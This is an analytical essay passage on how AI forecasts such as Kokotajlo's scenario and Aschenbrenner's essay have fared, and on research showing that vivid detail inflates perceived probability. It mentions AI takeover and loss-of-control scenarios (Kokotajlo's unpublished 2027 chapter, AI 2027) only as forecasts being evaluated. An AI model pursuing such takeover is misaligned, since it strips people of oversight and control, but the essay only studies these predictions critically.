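The score also omits Kokotajlo's boldest prediction, since graders have so far scored only years covered in the published part of his scenario. In a later note on the post, he explained that AI takes over in the 2027 chapter he left out, with a "singularity" (runaway technological change) between 2027 and 2029. He wanted this on record because many readers who expected such events to take more than 20 years had agreed with the published part without noticing that it was leading to them.

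### Situational Awareness after one year and two

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until spring 2024, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* that June. The essay is closer to an argument than a story, but it gives dates for many predictions. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

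He got to 2027 by extending trends. He expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow about 3.2-fold a year, and algorithms to improve at the same rate. Together, the two trends multiply to about tenfold growth a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to think.

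An audit of these figures after one year found that the essay's forecasts were broadly on track. Investment, chip production and electricity demand were close to the forecast, while revenue was several months behind. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, whereas his trend implied about 300,000.

The audit's agreement with him on algorithms is weaker evidence that he was right. The audit estimated that algorithms were improving by between 0.2 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which over three years is anywhere from a fourfold to a roughly 250-fold improvement. A forecast of 0.5 would fall within that range even if it were badly wrong.

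Some of the forecasts are difficult to grade. Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), written after a reading group spent ten weeks on his essay, considered this true of homework and exams but noted that AI agents still mostly failed at online tasks. It also asked whether he would be proved right if the predicted jump in ability came entirely from unhobbling. Anyone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive can say yes, but the source of the jump matters for forecasts beyond 2027 because unhobbling and larger training runs may reach their limits at different times.

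*How did Leopold do?* (2026) reassessed Aschenbrenner's forecast in March 2026. A person wrote the prompts, Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticized it. The review found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast, benchmark results were about where Aschenbrenner had expected, and the government's response was behind.

It marked revenue as somewhat behind, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest figure it found was $60 billion. But he expected revenue to double every six months, and at that rate $60 billion in mid-March becomes $100 billion around the end of July. So a grader could describe the same result as 40% too low or about a month late. When something grows this fast, an error in size looks much worse than the equivalent error in time.

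The first version of the evaluation barely covered the race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay. One reader saw no arms race, objecting that Chinese companies mostly copied American models and that China hadn't stolen any model weights in a state cyberattack. Another replied that Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024, but agreed that China's government wasn't pushing hard for AGI and was even discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips. The evaluator then added a section on China, concluding that competition had intensified as predicted and that most of the details were right.

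Aschenbrenner's prediction about open-weight models was more disputed. He expected these models to fade as companies kept their best algorithms secret, which would give the United States a lasting lead. One reader who keeps a scorecard of his predictions marked this as the clearest miss, because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. After others pointed out that many of these Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American systems (distillation), the reader wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be a fairer verdict.

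Aschenbrenner was right if he meant only that the very best model would stay closed. The broader claim, that secrecy would keep rivals far behind, matters more because his advice to lock down the laboratories relies on it. That claim seems wrong, partly because distillation lets a rival learn from a model's answers without stealing its weights. A gap of a few months on benchmarks could still hide a larger gap in real work, in which case he would deserve some credit.

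*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track by May 2026. He had predicted models that think for much longer before answering, a shortage of electrical power, and data centres that run on natural gas. According to the review, a reader of specialist newsletters and company presentations could have worked out most of this. The review found his political predictions much less accurate. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened.

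Some of those political ideas were recommendations, though, so they don't count as failed forecasts if nobody followed them. The government project was a forecast, and its deadline hasn't passed. His most famous claim may never be clearly proved right or wrong, because AGI in 2027 could have been "strikingly plausible" in 2024 even if it doesn't arrive then.

### A record without a story

For comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, with no story connecting them, and publicly grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

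On the same two measures, *What 2026 Looks Like* scored 54% and 67%. The samples are so small that the difference could easily be chance. The gap in full hits is about six percentage points, with a standard error of about ten if each prediction is treated as an independent trial. Kokotajlo was also forecasting up to three years ahead instead of one, which is harder. But his 35 claims include "the hype is building", which is much easier to get right than a prediction that a named company will pass a stated threshold by a deadline.

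The report says that most of its predictions concern events that rarely happen in a given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If that is right, 48% is an impressive success rate. If each of the 69 predicted events had a 20% chance, about 14 would be expected to happen, and 33 did. But if each had a 50% chance, 33 is about what coin flips would give. Readers can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth because the report doesn't include a probability for each event or the score of a simple forecast for comparison.

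In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, the predictions scored 75% with half credit on what companies would do, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, so one different result would have changed either score a lot. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in the two AI scenarios.

Many of the failed predictions described events that did happen, but later than forecast. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the authors kept their original verdict because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". An author who grades scenarios by their general direction would have counted the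 prediction as a success.

### Forecasts for the year 2000 and after

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* includes a list of 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged the list and rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization that reviewed the book in 2017, considered Albright's method reasonable.

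If Kahn and Wiener used "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 80%, at least 80 of their 100 forecasts should have come true. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. Their failed forecasts included undersea colonies and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications proved correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Chips became more capable and cheaper for decades, while undersea houses did not. Albright recommends looking for sustained trends of this kind, because falling costs let more people experiment with a technology, which keeps the trend going.

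Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar divide in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They assessed predictions that military writers had made in the 1990s about the technology of 2020. The predictions were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Even so, experts have often underestimated information technology. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that the success of mobile phones and computers surprised some of their inventors.

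When Collier and Kokotajlo discussed his mistake about chip factories, she raised the same divide, suggesting that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long it takes to build physical things. He called this a myth, and pointed out that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots and had predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon. Neither example answers her very well, because chatbots spread through phones and computers that people already owned, and Waymo was selling driverless rides in a few American cities by 2023, a year in which his scenario shows no sign of self-driving cars. One mistake about factories is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Albright found.

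Arb Research developed its scoring system to grade the predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, had made in earnest. Holden Karnofsky, then at the organization now called Coefficient Giving, used the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022) to examine whether the record was so bad that nobody should plan around long-range forecasts. He thought it wasn't, although Asimov had done much better than Heinlein.

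Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, or 41% with half credit, and were made an average of 36 years ahead. He was right less often than Kokotajlo, but about harder things and over a much longer period. His smartness score of 2.50 implies an average difficulty of about 3.0 for the predictions that earned him points, compared with 2.4 for Kokotajlo.

| Forecasts | How far ahead | Who graded them | Fully right | With half credit |
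|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 1 to 3 years | One reader, in about an hour | 54% | 67% |
| State of AI Report | 1 year | Its authors | 48% | 57% |
| Kahn and Wiener | Up to 33 years | A panel | Under 50% | Not comparable |
| Asimov | 36 years on average | Arb Research | Not comparable | 41% |

### Why graders reach different totals

The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009 and called 78% of them entirely correct. Volunteers recruited by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong assessed 172 statements about 2009 from one of Kurzweil's books and judged fewer than half true or weakly true. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

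The three did not grade identical lists, but much of the gap comes from how strictly they read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery by 2009. Such products existed by then but were not common, so a lenient grader would mark the prediction right and a strict one would mark it wrong. Luu also considered Arb's grading too lenient and disagreed with Karnofsky's conclusion that the futurists' record was fine.

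Rules about lateness and partial credit can matter just as much. Suppose a futurist made 20 predictions. Six came true on time, four came true five years late, five were half right and five were wrong.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only full successes on time | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Half credit for half right | 8.5 of 20 | 43% |
| Half credit, and lateness forgiven | 12.5 of 20 | 63% |
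| Lateness forgiven, half-right ones dropped as ambiguous | 10 of 15 | 67% |

All four scoring rules are defensible, but the highest score is more than twice the lowest. Quoting a futurist's hit rate without the rule used to calculate it therefore leaves out much of the information.

Graders must also decide what counts as a prediction, because a story doesn't list its predictions separately. The person who graded *What 2026 Looks Like* also used an AI model, o3-mini, to extract predictions from the text. It listed 29, and the grader accepted 23 as valid. It missed several claims, merged others, and found two that the grader had overlooked. A paragraph split into five easy claims and one hard one will score better than the same paragraph treated as a single claim.

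Two people can judge the same prediction differently. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the previous year's models. The grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss, telling Kokotajlo that some bigger models had come out that year, and he agreed. Kokotajlo never put a number on "substantially," so either verdict is reasonable.

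### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Donella Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to produce several exploratory scenarios for the world up to 2100. In many of them, growth continues for decades and then turns into collapse. Researchers now have half a century of data to compare with the scenarios.

In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner checked three of the book's scenarios against data up to 2000. The world had stayed closest to the "standard run", in which society continues as before and collapses around the middle of the 21st century. The comparison attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to confirm the book's most alarming scenario.

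Gaya Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and four scenarios in *Update to Limits to Growth*. The scenario that fit best in Turner's comparison was no longer among the two closest. One of those two assumes that the world has twice as many natural resources, and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress, and has declines but no collapse. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilize the world fit worst, though often not by much.

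The ranking could change so easily because the scenarios are similar until about 2020 and diverge widely only after that. Suppose two scenarios differ by 2% in industrial output in 2010, and errors in the data and the model typically amount to 5%. If the real figure exactly matches the first scenario, the likelihood ratio in its favour is only about 1.08, assuming normally distributed errors. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 52%. If the scenarios differ by 20% in 2035 and the real figure again exactly matches the first, the ratio is about 3,000.

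Thirty years of close agreement therefore showed that the model had described the world's growth accurately, but not whether that growth would end in collapse. Similarly, if AI scenarios have the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 but different ones for later years, their accuracy in those two years can't show which is right about what follows.

### Which forecasts people remember

People looked back at *What 2026 Looks Like* because it seemed to have come true. They would have had little reason to grade a 2021 scenario in which AI stalled, or in which robots filled the streets by 2024. People remember some failures as jokes, such as predictions of underwater cities, but they mostly forget ordinary wrong forecasts. The hit rates of remembered scenarios therefore overstate the accuracy of scenarios in general.

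A rough calculation shows how much picking the best of many scenarios can inflate a score. Suppose 20 equally skilled people each wrote a scenario with 35 gradable claims, and every claim had a 40% chance of coming true. An average scenario would get 14 claims right. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is √(35 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 2.9 claims. The luckiest of the 20 would usually score about 1.9 standard deviations above average. That means 19 or 20 correct claims, or about 55%, which is almost exactly what Kokotajlo scored.

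Luck matters more when the claims in a scenario turn out true or false together, as they often do. The last column assumes that claims come in groups of three that are either all true or all false.

| Scenarios written | Typical best score, separate claims | Typical best score, linked claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% |
| 20 | 55% | 67% |

In this example, remembering only the winner adds 10 to 27 percentage points. In 2021, Kokotajlo described such detailed stories as neglected, so a pool of five seems more realistic than one of 20. The correction would then be about 10 to 17 points, reducing his 54% to around 40%. That correction is probably too large, because forecasters differ in skill and the best score in a real group partly reflects it. He had also challenged anyone who held the scenario's errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one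 they had written in 2021. That is a fair test of his critics, but it doesn't show how many other scenarios were written and forgotten.

Other records need less correction for selection. Kahn and Wiener's list was well known long before 2000, and Albright's panel judged all 100 of its items. Aschenbrenner's essay became famous within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it would be. The State of AI Report has committed to grading every prediction, including embarrassing misses.

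Starting in 1984, Tetlock collected forecasts before anyone knew the results, so none of the failures could be left out. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*, sums up his findings as "experts make for terrible forecasters". She adds that his original study didn't compare the experts with the skilled amateurs he later became known for finding. Still, experts look much worse in his data than in collections of famous predictions that came true.

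*AI 2027* also had a large audience before anyone could check its predictions, so its grades need little correction of this kind. Its initial reputation needs more, because much of it came from the success of *What 2026 Looks Like*.

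## Does added detail make a scenario seem more probable than it is?

Added detail often makes a scenario seem more probable than it is. By the chain rule, adding an event to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. Yet people tend to find the longer story more likely if the new event explains the outcome or fits what they already expect. Psychologists disagree about how much of this is an error, and some details should make a reader think an outcome more likely. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect in readers of an AI scenario, although a few have come close.

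### Linda and the break in relations

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told students about an invented woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

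Tversky and Kahneman gave people a sketch of a woman named Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable, but 85% of 142 undergraduates chose it. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. When people had to rank both statements in a list of eight, doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability made this mistake about as often as beginners. The sketch was responsible, since almost everyone ranked the statements correctly when Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman.

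Another of their experiments was much more like reading a scenario. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Two similar comparisons gave smaller differences.

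| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and a US–Soviet break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil use: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and a 30% fall in use: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

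The gap in the Polish example understates the inconsistency, because a break in relations could also have happened for other reasons. If an invasion accounted for half the probability of a break, the group that gave 0.47% to both events together should have given 0.94% to the break alone, nearly seven times the other group's figure. But the forecasters answered on a nine-point scale that went from 0.1% to 0.5% in a single step, so the groups differed by only about one step. The outcome can't be used to tell which group was closer, because neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, as both groups had expected.

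### Why a better story feels likelier

Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches one's picture of the person or situation. Extra detail can improve that match even though it can't raise the probability. Linda seems like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" alone. When other students ranked the statements by how well they fitted Linda, their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the probability rankings.

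In a forecast, the added event usually supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman, Mr. P., who had a smuggling conviction and was under police investigation. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. A second group judged the statement that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The second statement is narrower, because he could have killed the employee for other reasons.

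They found that a motive or cause has this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely itself and isn't obvious. The last condition may explain why the oil example produced a smaller gap, because anyone who imagines Americans using 30% less oil probably thinks of higher prices without a reminder.

*AI 2027* has many links of this kind. The theft of Agent-2 explains why the race is close, and the close race explains why OpenBrain takes risks. Tversky and Kahneman warned that an analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences.

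Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* extends the warning to futurists who present a package of claims. Evidence for one claim makes the others seem more believable because the futurist tells them all as one story. Yudkowsky asks where each detail came from. In a story where China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows, for example, he asks how the author knows it will be China. A reader of *AI 2027* could easily let evidence for one part of the scenario make another part seem more likely. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports the early chapters, but it has very little bearing on whether China will steal a model.

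### What the critics explained

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that most of these errors shouldn't be called fallacies because they don't violate probability theory. He said researchers had ignored the difference between a single case and a relative frequency. For someone who thinks probabilities describe only how often things happen in a group, the probability that Linda is a bank teller has no correct value.

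People make this mistake less often when asked about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked respondents about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher answer to the second question. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did. The figure dropped to 11% when respondents also estimated how many of the men were over 55. People seem to understand that part of a group can't be larger than the whole group, and to apply this rule when they can picture the groups.

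Readers of a dated scenario don't get this help, because they see one version of 2027 and nobody asks them how many of 100 possible versions include a theft. So although the frequency results show that the error isn't built into human reasoning, they give little reason to think that readers of scenarios avoid it.

Other critics blame the language of the questions. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) points out that "and" doesn't always work as it does in logic. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. Gigerenzer and Hertwig also think that many people take "probable" to mean something like "believable". A feminist bank teller is a more believable account of Linda, so on that reading their answer was sensible. *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and,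 yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) rejects the argument about "and".

Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out several misunderstandings. One of their tests avoided the words "and" and "probable" by having students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one, probably because it had a more typical share of greens.

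They also asked doctors about patients' symptoms. Most of the doctors thought a patient was more likely to have a typical symptom and an unusual one together than to have the unusual one alone. The doctors might have read the unusual symptom, "partial paralysis", as "partial paralysis and nothing else", but 60 of the 62 who answered a question about this said they hadn't.

In Istanbul each forecaster saw only one statement. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, nobody could therefore have taken the shorter one to mean "a break but no invasion". A forecaster might still have given too low an estimate by picturing a break with no apparent cause and finding it hard to believe, since the question covered a break for any reason.

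In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Jason Collins agrees with Gigerenzer that many of the proposed mental shortcuts need closer examination, but has much less sympathy for his attempt to discredit the findings. Collins's view seems right. The share of people who make the error depends heavily on the question, and Tversky and Kahneman chose their questions to produce errors, so 85% isn't an estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life. The criticisms weaken the results for one-off forecasts with a causal story much less, and those results are the ones that matter for scenarios.

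### When a detail should change a reader's mind

The Istanbul study doesn't show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent, because each forecaster judged only one of the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman call such results "conjunction errors" and reserve "fallacy" for errors made by people who compare the two statements directly. At least one group was wrong, but it could have been the group that saw no mention of Poland.

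Suppose a forecaster considers spy scandals and trade disputes, but not Poland, and gives a break in relations a 0.1% chance. A colleague then mentions Poland, and she decides that an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 40% of the time. That adds 0.4%, so she should now give a break a 0.5% chance and an invasion followed by a break a 0.4% chance. If one group of forecasters answers as she did before the conversation and another as she did afterwards, the longer statement will get four times the probability of the shorter one. Neither group has broken a rule of probability, because the second group learned something useful from the added detail.

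This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and professional forecasters in July 1982 could hardly have forgotten it. But people often fail to think of things they know. Maguire (2018) goes further in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, arguing that judgments like these are seldom mistakes.

The theft in *AI 2027* could be useful information in this sense to a reader who had assumed that China would need many years to catch up and had never considered stolen weights. That reader should now think a close race more likely. The 25 servers and the early-morning alarm aren't further reasons to expect a theft, so if they make it feel more likely, that increase is an error.

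The reader also shouldn't raise the estimate by more than the new route adds. In the example above, learning about Poland justified an increase from 0.1% to 0.5%. A forecaster could easily go much further, because the invasion is now what they picture most vividly.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Other psychologists have found that people think an event is more likely after imagining it. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carroll attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind.

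Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same with events in people's own lives, such as being arrested or winning a contest. The researchers also told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Imagining an outcome can evidently affect choices people control, such as whether to subscribe, but they don't control whether China steals a model.

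In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many studies of this kind and argued more broadly that people have to treat an outcome as true for a while to explain or imagine it. They then interpret evidence as if the outcome were true and look for more evidence that fits, and they keep seeing the problem this way after the exercise ends. Readers of a scenario have to accept it temporarily in the same way. To follow the later months of *AI 2027*, for example, they have to suppose that the events of the earlier months happened.

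But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others were given ones that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them, but those who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

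If this applies to AI, detail should do the most to make familiar events seem probable. Readers can easily picture a stolen file or a worried president, but they may have more trouble picturing the human-like creatures in the race ending. Such a strange incidental detail could make them doubt the claim that people may lose control of AI.

AI systems now make it easy to put readers into the story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps people write about their own lives under a possible future policy or disaster. In two studies, one on cuts to science funding (about 1,000 people) and one on cyberattacks on satellites (about 900), people who wrote such a story felt closer to the risk than people who read a fixed story by experts. The difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation, which means the average writer would feel closer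 to the risk than about 64% of the readers.

Feeling closer to a risk didn't always change what people wanted done about it. Support for policies was 0.54 standard deviations higher than with the fixed story in the satellite study, but only 0.16 higher in the funding study. The funding comparison is also less well controlled, because the writers described a long wait for a specialist while the readers got a story about a girl whose cancer was cured. Neither study was about AI futures, and the main results concern closeness and policy support rather than probability. But both found larger effects on people who knew little about the subject, and many readers of AI scenarios know little about AI.

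### Parts that add up to more than the whole

A single scenario adds detail by adding events to one path. A writer can also add detail by listing more of the ways an outcome could happen. The list shouldn't change the outcome's probability, since "AI causes a disaster" already includes every way AI could cause one. But people usually give a higher probability once they see the list.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is:

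P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support for a general description tends to grow when someone breaks it into specific parts, a step Tversky and Koehler called unpacking. The parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make known ones more prominent.

In the following example, all the support values are invented.

| Description judged on its own | Support for it | Support against it | Judged probability |
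|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a disaster by 2040 | 2.0 | 8 | 20% |
| A misaligned AI takes control | 1.2 | 9 | 12% |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pandemic | 1.0 | 9 | 10% |
| Rivalry over AI starts a major war | 0.8 | 9 | 8% |
| AI causes a disaster in some other way | 0.5 | 9 | 5% |

The last four rows cover everything in the first row. If the four kinds of disaster can't happen together, their probabilities should add up to 20%, but they add up to 35%. If the person sees the four parts as one list, support theory predicts a combined support of up to 3.5, which would give a probability of 3.5 / (3.5 + 8), or about 30%.

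Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the person reads a list of ways to avoid disaster, and this raises the support for "no disaster" from 8 to 12, the judged probability of disaster falls to 2 / 14, or about 14%. The same person, with the same knowledge, could therefore say anything from 14% to 30% depending on which side an author describes in detail.

Real judgments follow this pattern. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, one group gave natural causes a 58% chance, while another gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and all other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) later found an exception that resembles the one for imagined illnesses. When the listed examples were atypical, people judged the event less probable than when it was described only in general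 terms.

Tetlock tested whether experts do the same with political futures, using scenario planning, which its supporters hope will open closed minds. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed possible futures for Canada, including the separation of Quebec, and for Japan. The experts gave each future a higher probability as they considered it in more detail. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to more than one, so they could not all be right.

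The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, were more affected than those he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory. Hedgehogs found it easier to dismiss a scenario that didn't fit their theory. Foxes were better forecasters in the rest of his research, but the open-mindedness that usually helped them also led them to believe too many scenarios.

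Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't fully correct the effect of added detail. Suppose an expert gives Quebec's departure from Canada a probability of 20%, a new constitution 30% and little change 50%. After reading a detailed account of each, she raises them to 40%, 45% and 55%, which total 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but leaves departure at 29% instead of the original 20%. She may have learned something that justifies the increase, or she may just have been swayed by a well-told story.

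Experts whose probabilities add up to more than 100% can at least see that something has gone wrong. People who read the British government's five scenarios for 2030 aren't asked for probabilities, so they could come away thinking that each scenario is quite likely without noticing that this can't be true of all five.

### From possible to probable

A scenario can therefore persuade people without being a good guide to how likely an event is. *Scenarios and Acceptance of Forecasts* (Gregory and Duran, 2001), a review of the research for a forecasting handbook, concluded that people who imagine an event through a scenario generally come to expect it more, although in some conditions they expect it less. It recommended using scenarios to get people to accept a forecast, and its advice includes using typical events, clear causal links and a story that includes the reader.

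That advice is useful to someone with a sound forecast that people are ignoring. An official who isn't moved by pandemic statistics may take the risk seriously after reading about one overwhelmed hospital. But the same methods work for an unsound forecast, and a reader can't tell whether a forecast is sound from how convincing the story feels.

In a 2020 Brookings paper on futurists, Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson see good reasons for planners to ask what is possible instead of what is likely. Before the September 2001 attacks, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did nothing because they thought the plot highly unlikely. A planner who treats small probabilities as zero will never prepare for such an event.

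People start to treat a possible scenario as a likely one without noticing. Montgomery and Nelson write that this happens especially with frightening scenarios, because fear leads people to neglect probability. They cite an estimate that 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. This overemphasis affected real policy. Preparing for a surprise attack meant keeping weapons ready to fire at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

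They also claim that the more detailed and vivid an AI scenario is, the likelier it will seem. They base this on general research about conjunctions, not on experiments with AI scenarios, and the disease study suggests that the claim is too simple. Detail that readers find hard to picture can make a scenario seem less likely.

### Experiments on readers of AI texts

The closest thing to a test with an actual AI forecast is a survey of 111 AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future. Another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction or AGI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are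 generally overstated".

The experts became slightly more worried on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the texts. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". This suggests that a short, vivid passage doesn't easily move people who already have views on the subject, but the evidence is weak because only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Field also measured agreement with general statements, not probabilities, and the texts differed in their arguments and authors as well as their detail.

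Members of the public seem to change their views more readily. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of about 147,000 in favour of a change over no change, compared with about 37 for the second. But the result on whether people might lose control of AI, the belief most relevant to *AI 2027*, was inconclusive. The study also used existing articles rather than a story, and it compared the same readers before and after without varying how much detail they saw.

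*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports estimates from 89 people at a Harvard event, collected before and after a talk and discussion about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book. The event included arguments and questions, so the rise can't show how much a story adds on its own.

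UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date in a forecast. They had 2,440 American adults read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no such forecast. ScienceBlog dates the survey to March 2024. UC Merced reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses. A date alone apparently doesn't persuade many people. It might persuade more of them if it followed a chain of events that seemed to lead to it, but the experiment didn't test that.

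The Istanbul study would be fairly easy to repeat with AI scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked a panel of experts about detailed ones. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes the fast scenario as combining prizewinning novels by AI, research that takes days instead of years, software work beyond any human engineer and new cures for cancer. One group could judge the probability of all four together and another the probability of only the cures. If the first group gave a higher number, the added detail would have raised the estimated probability when it should have lowered it.

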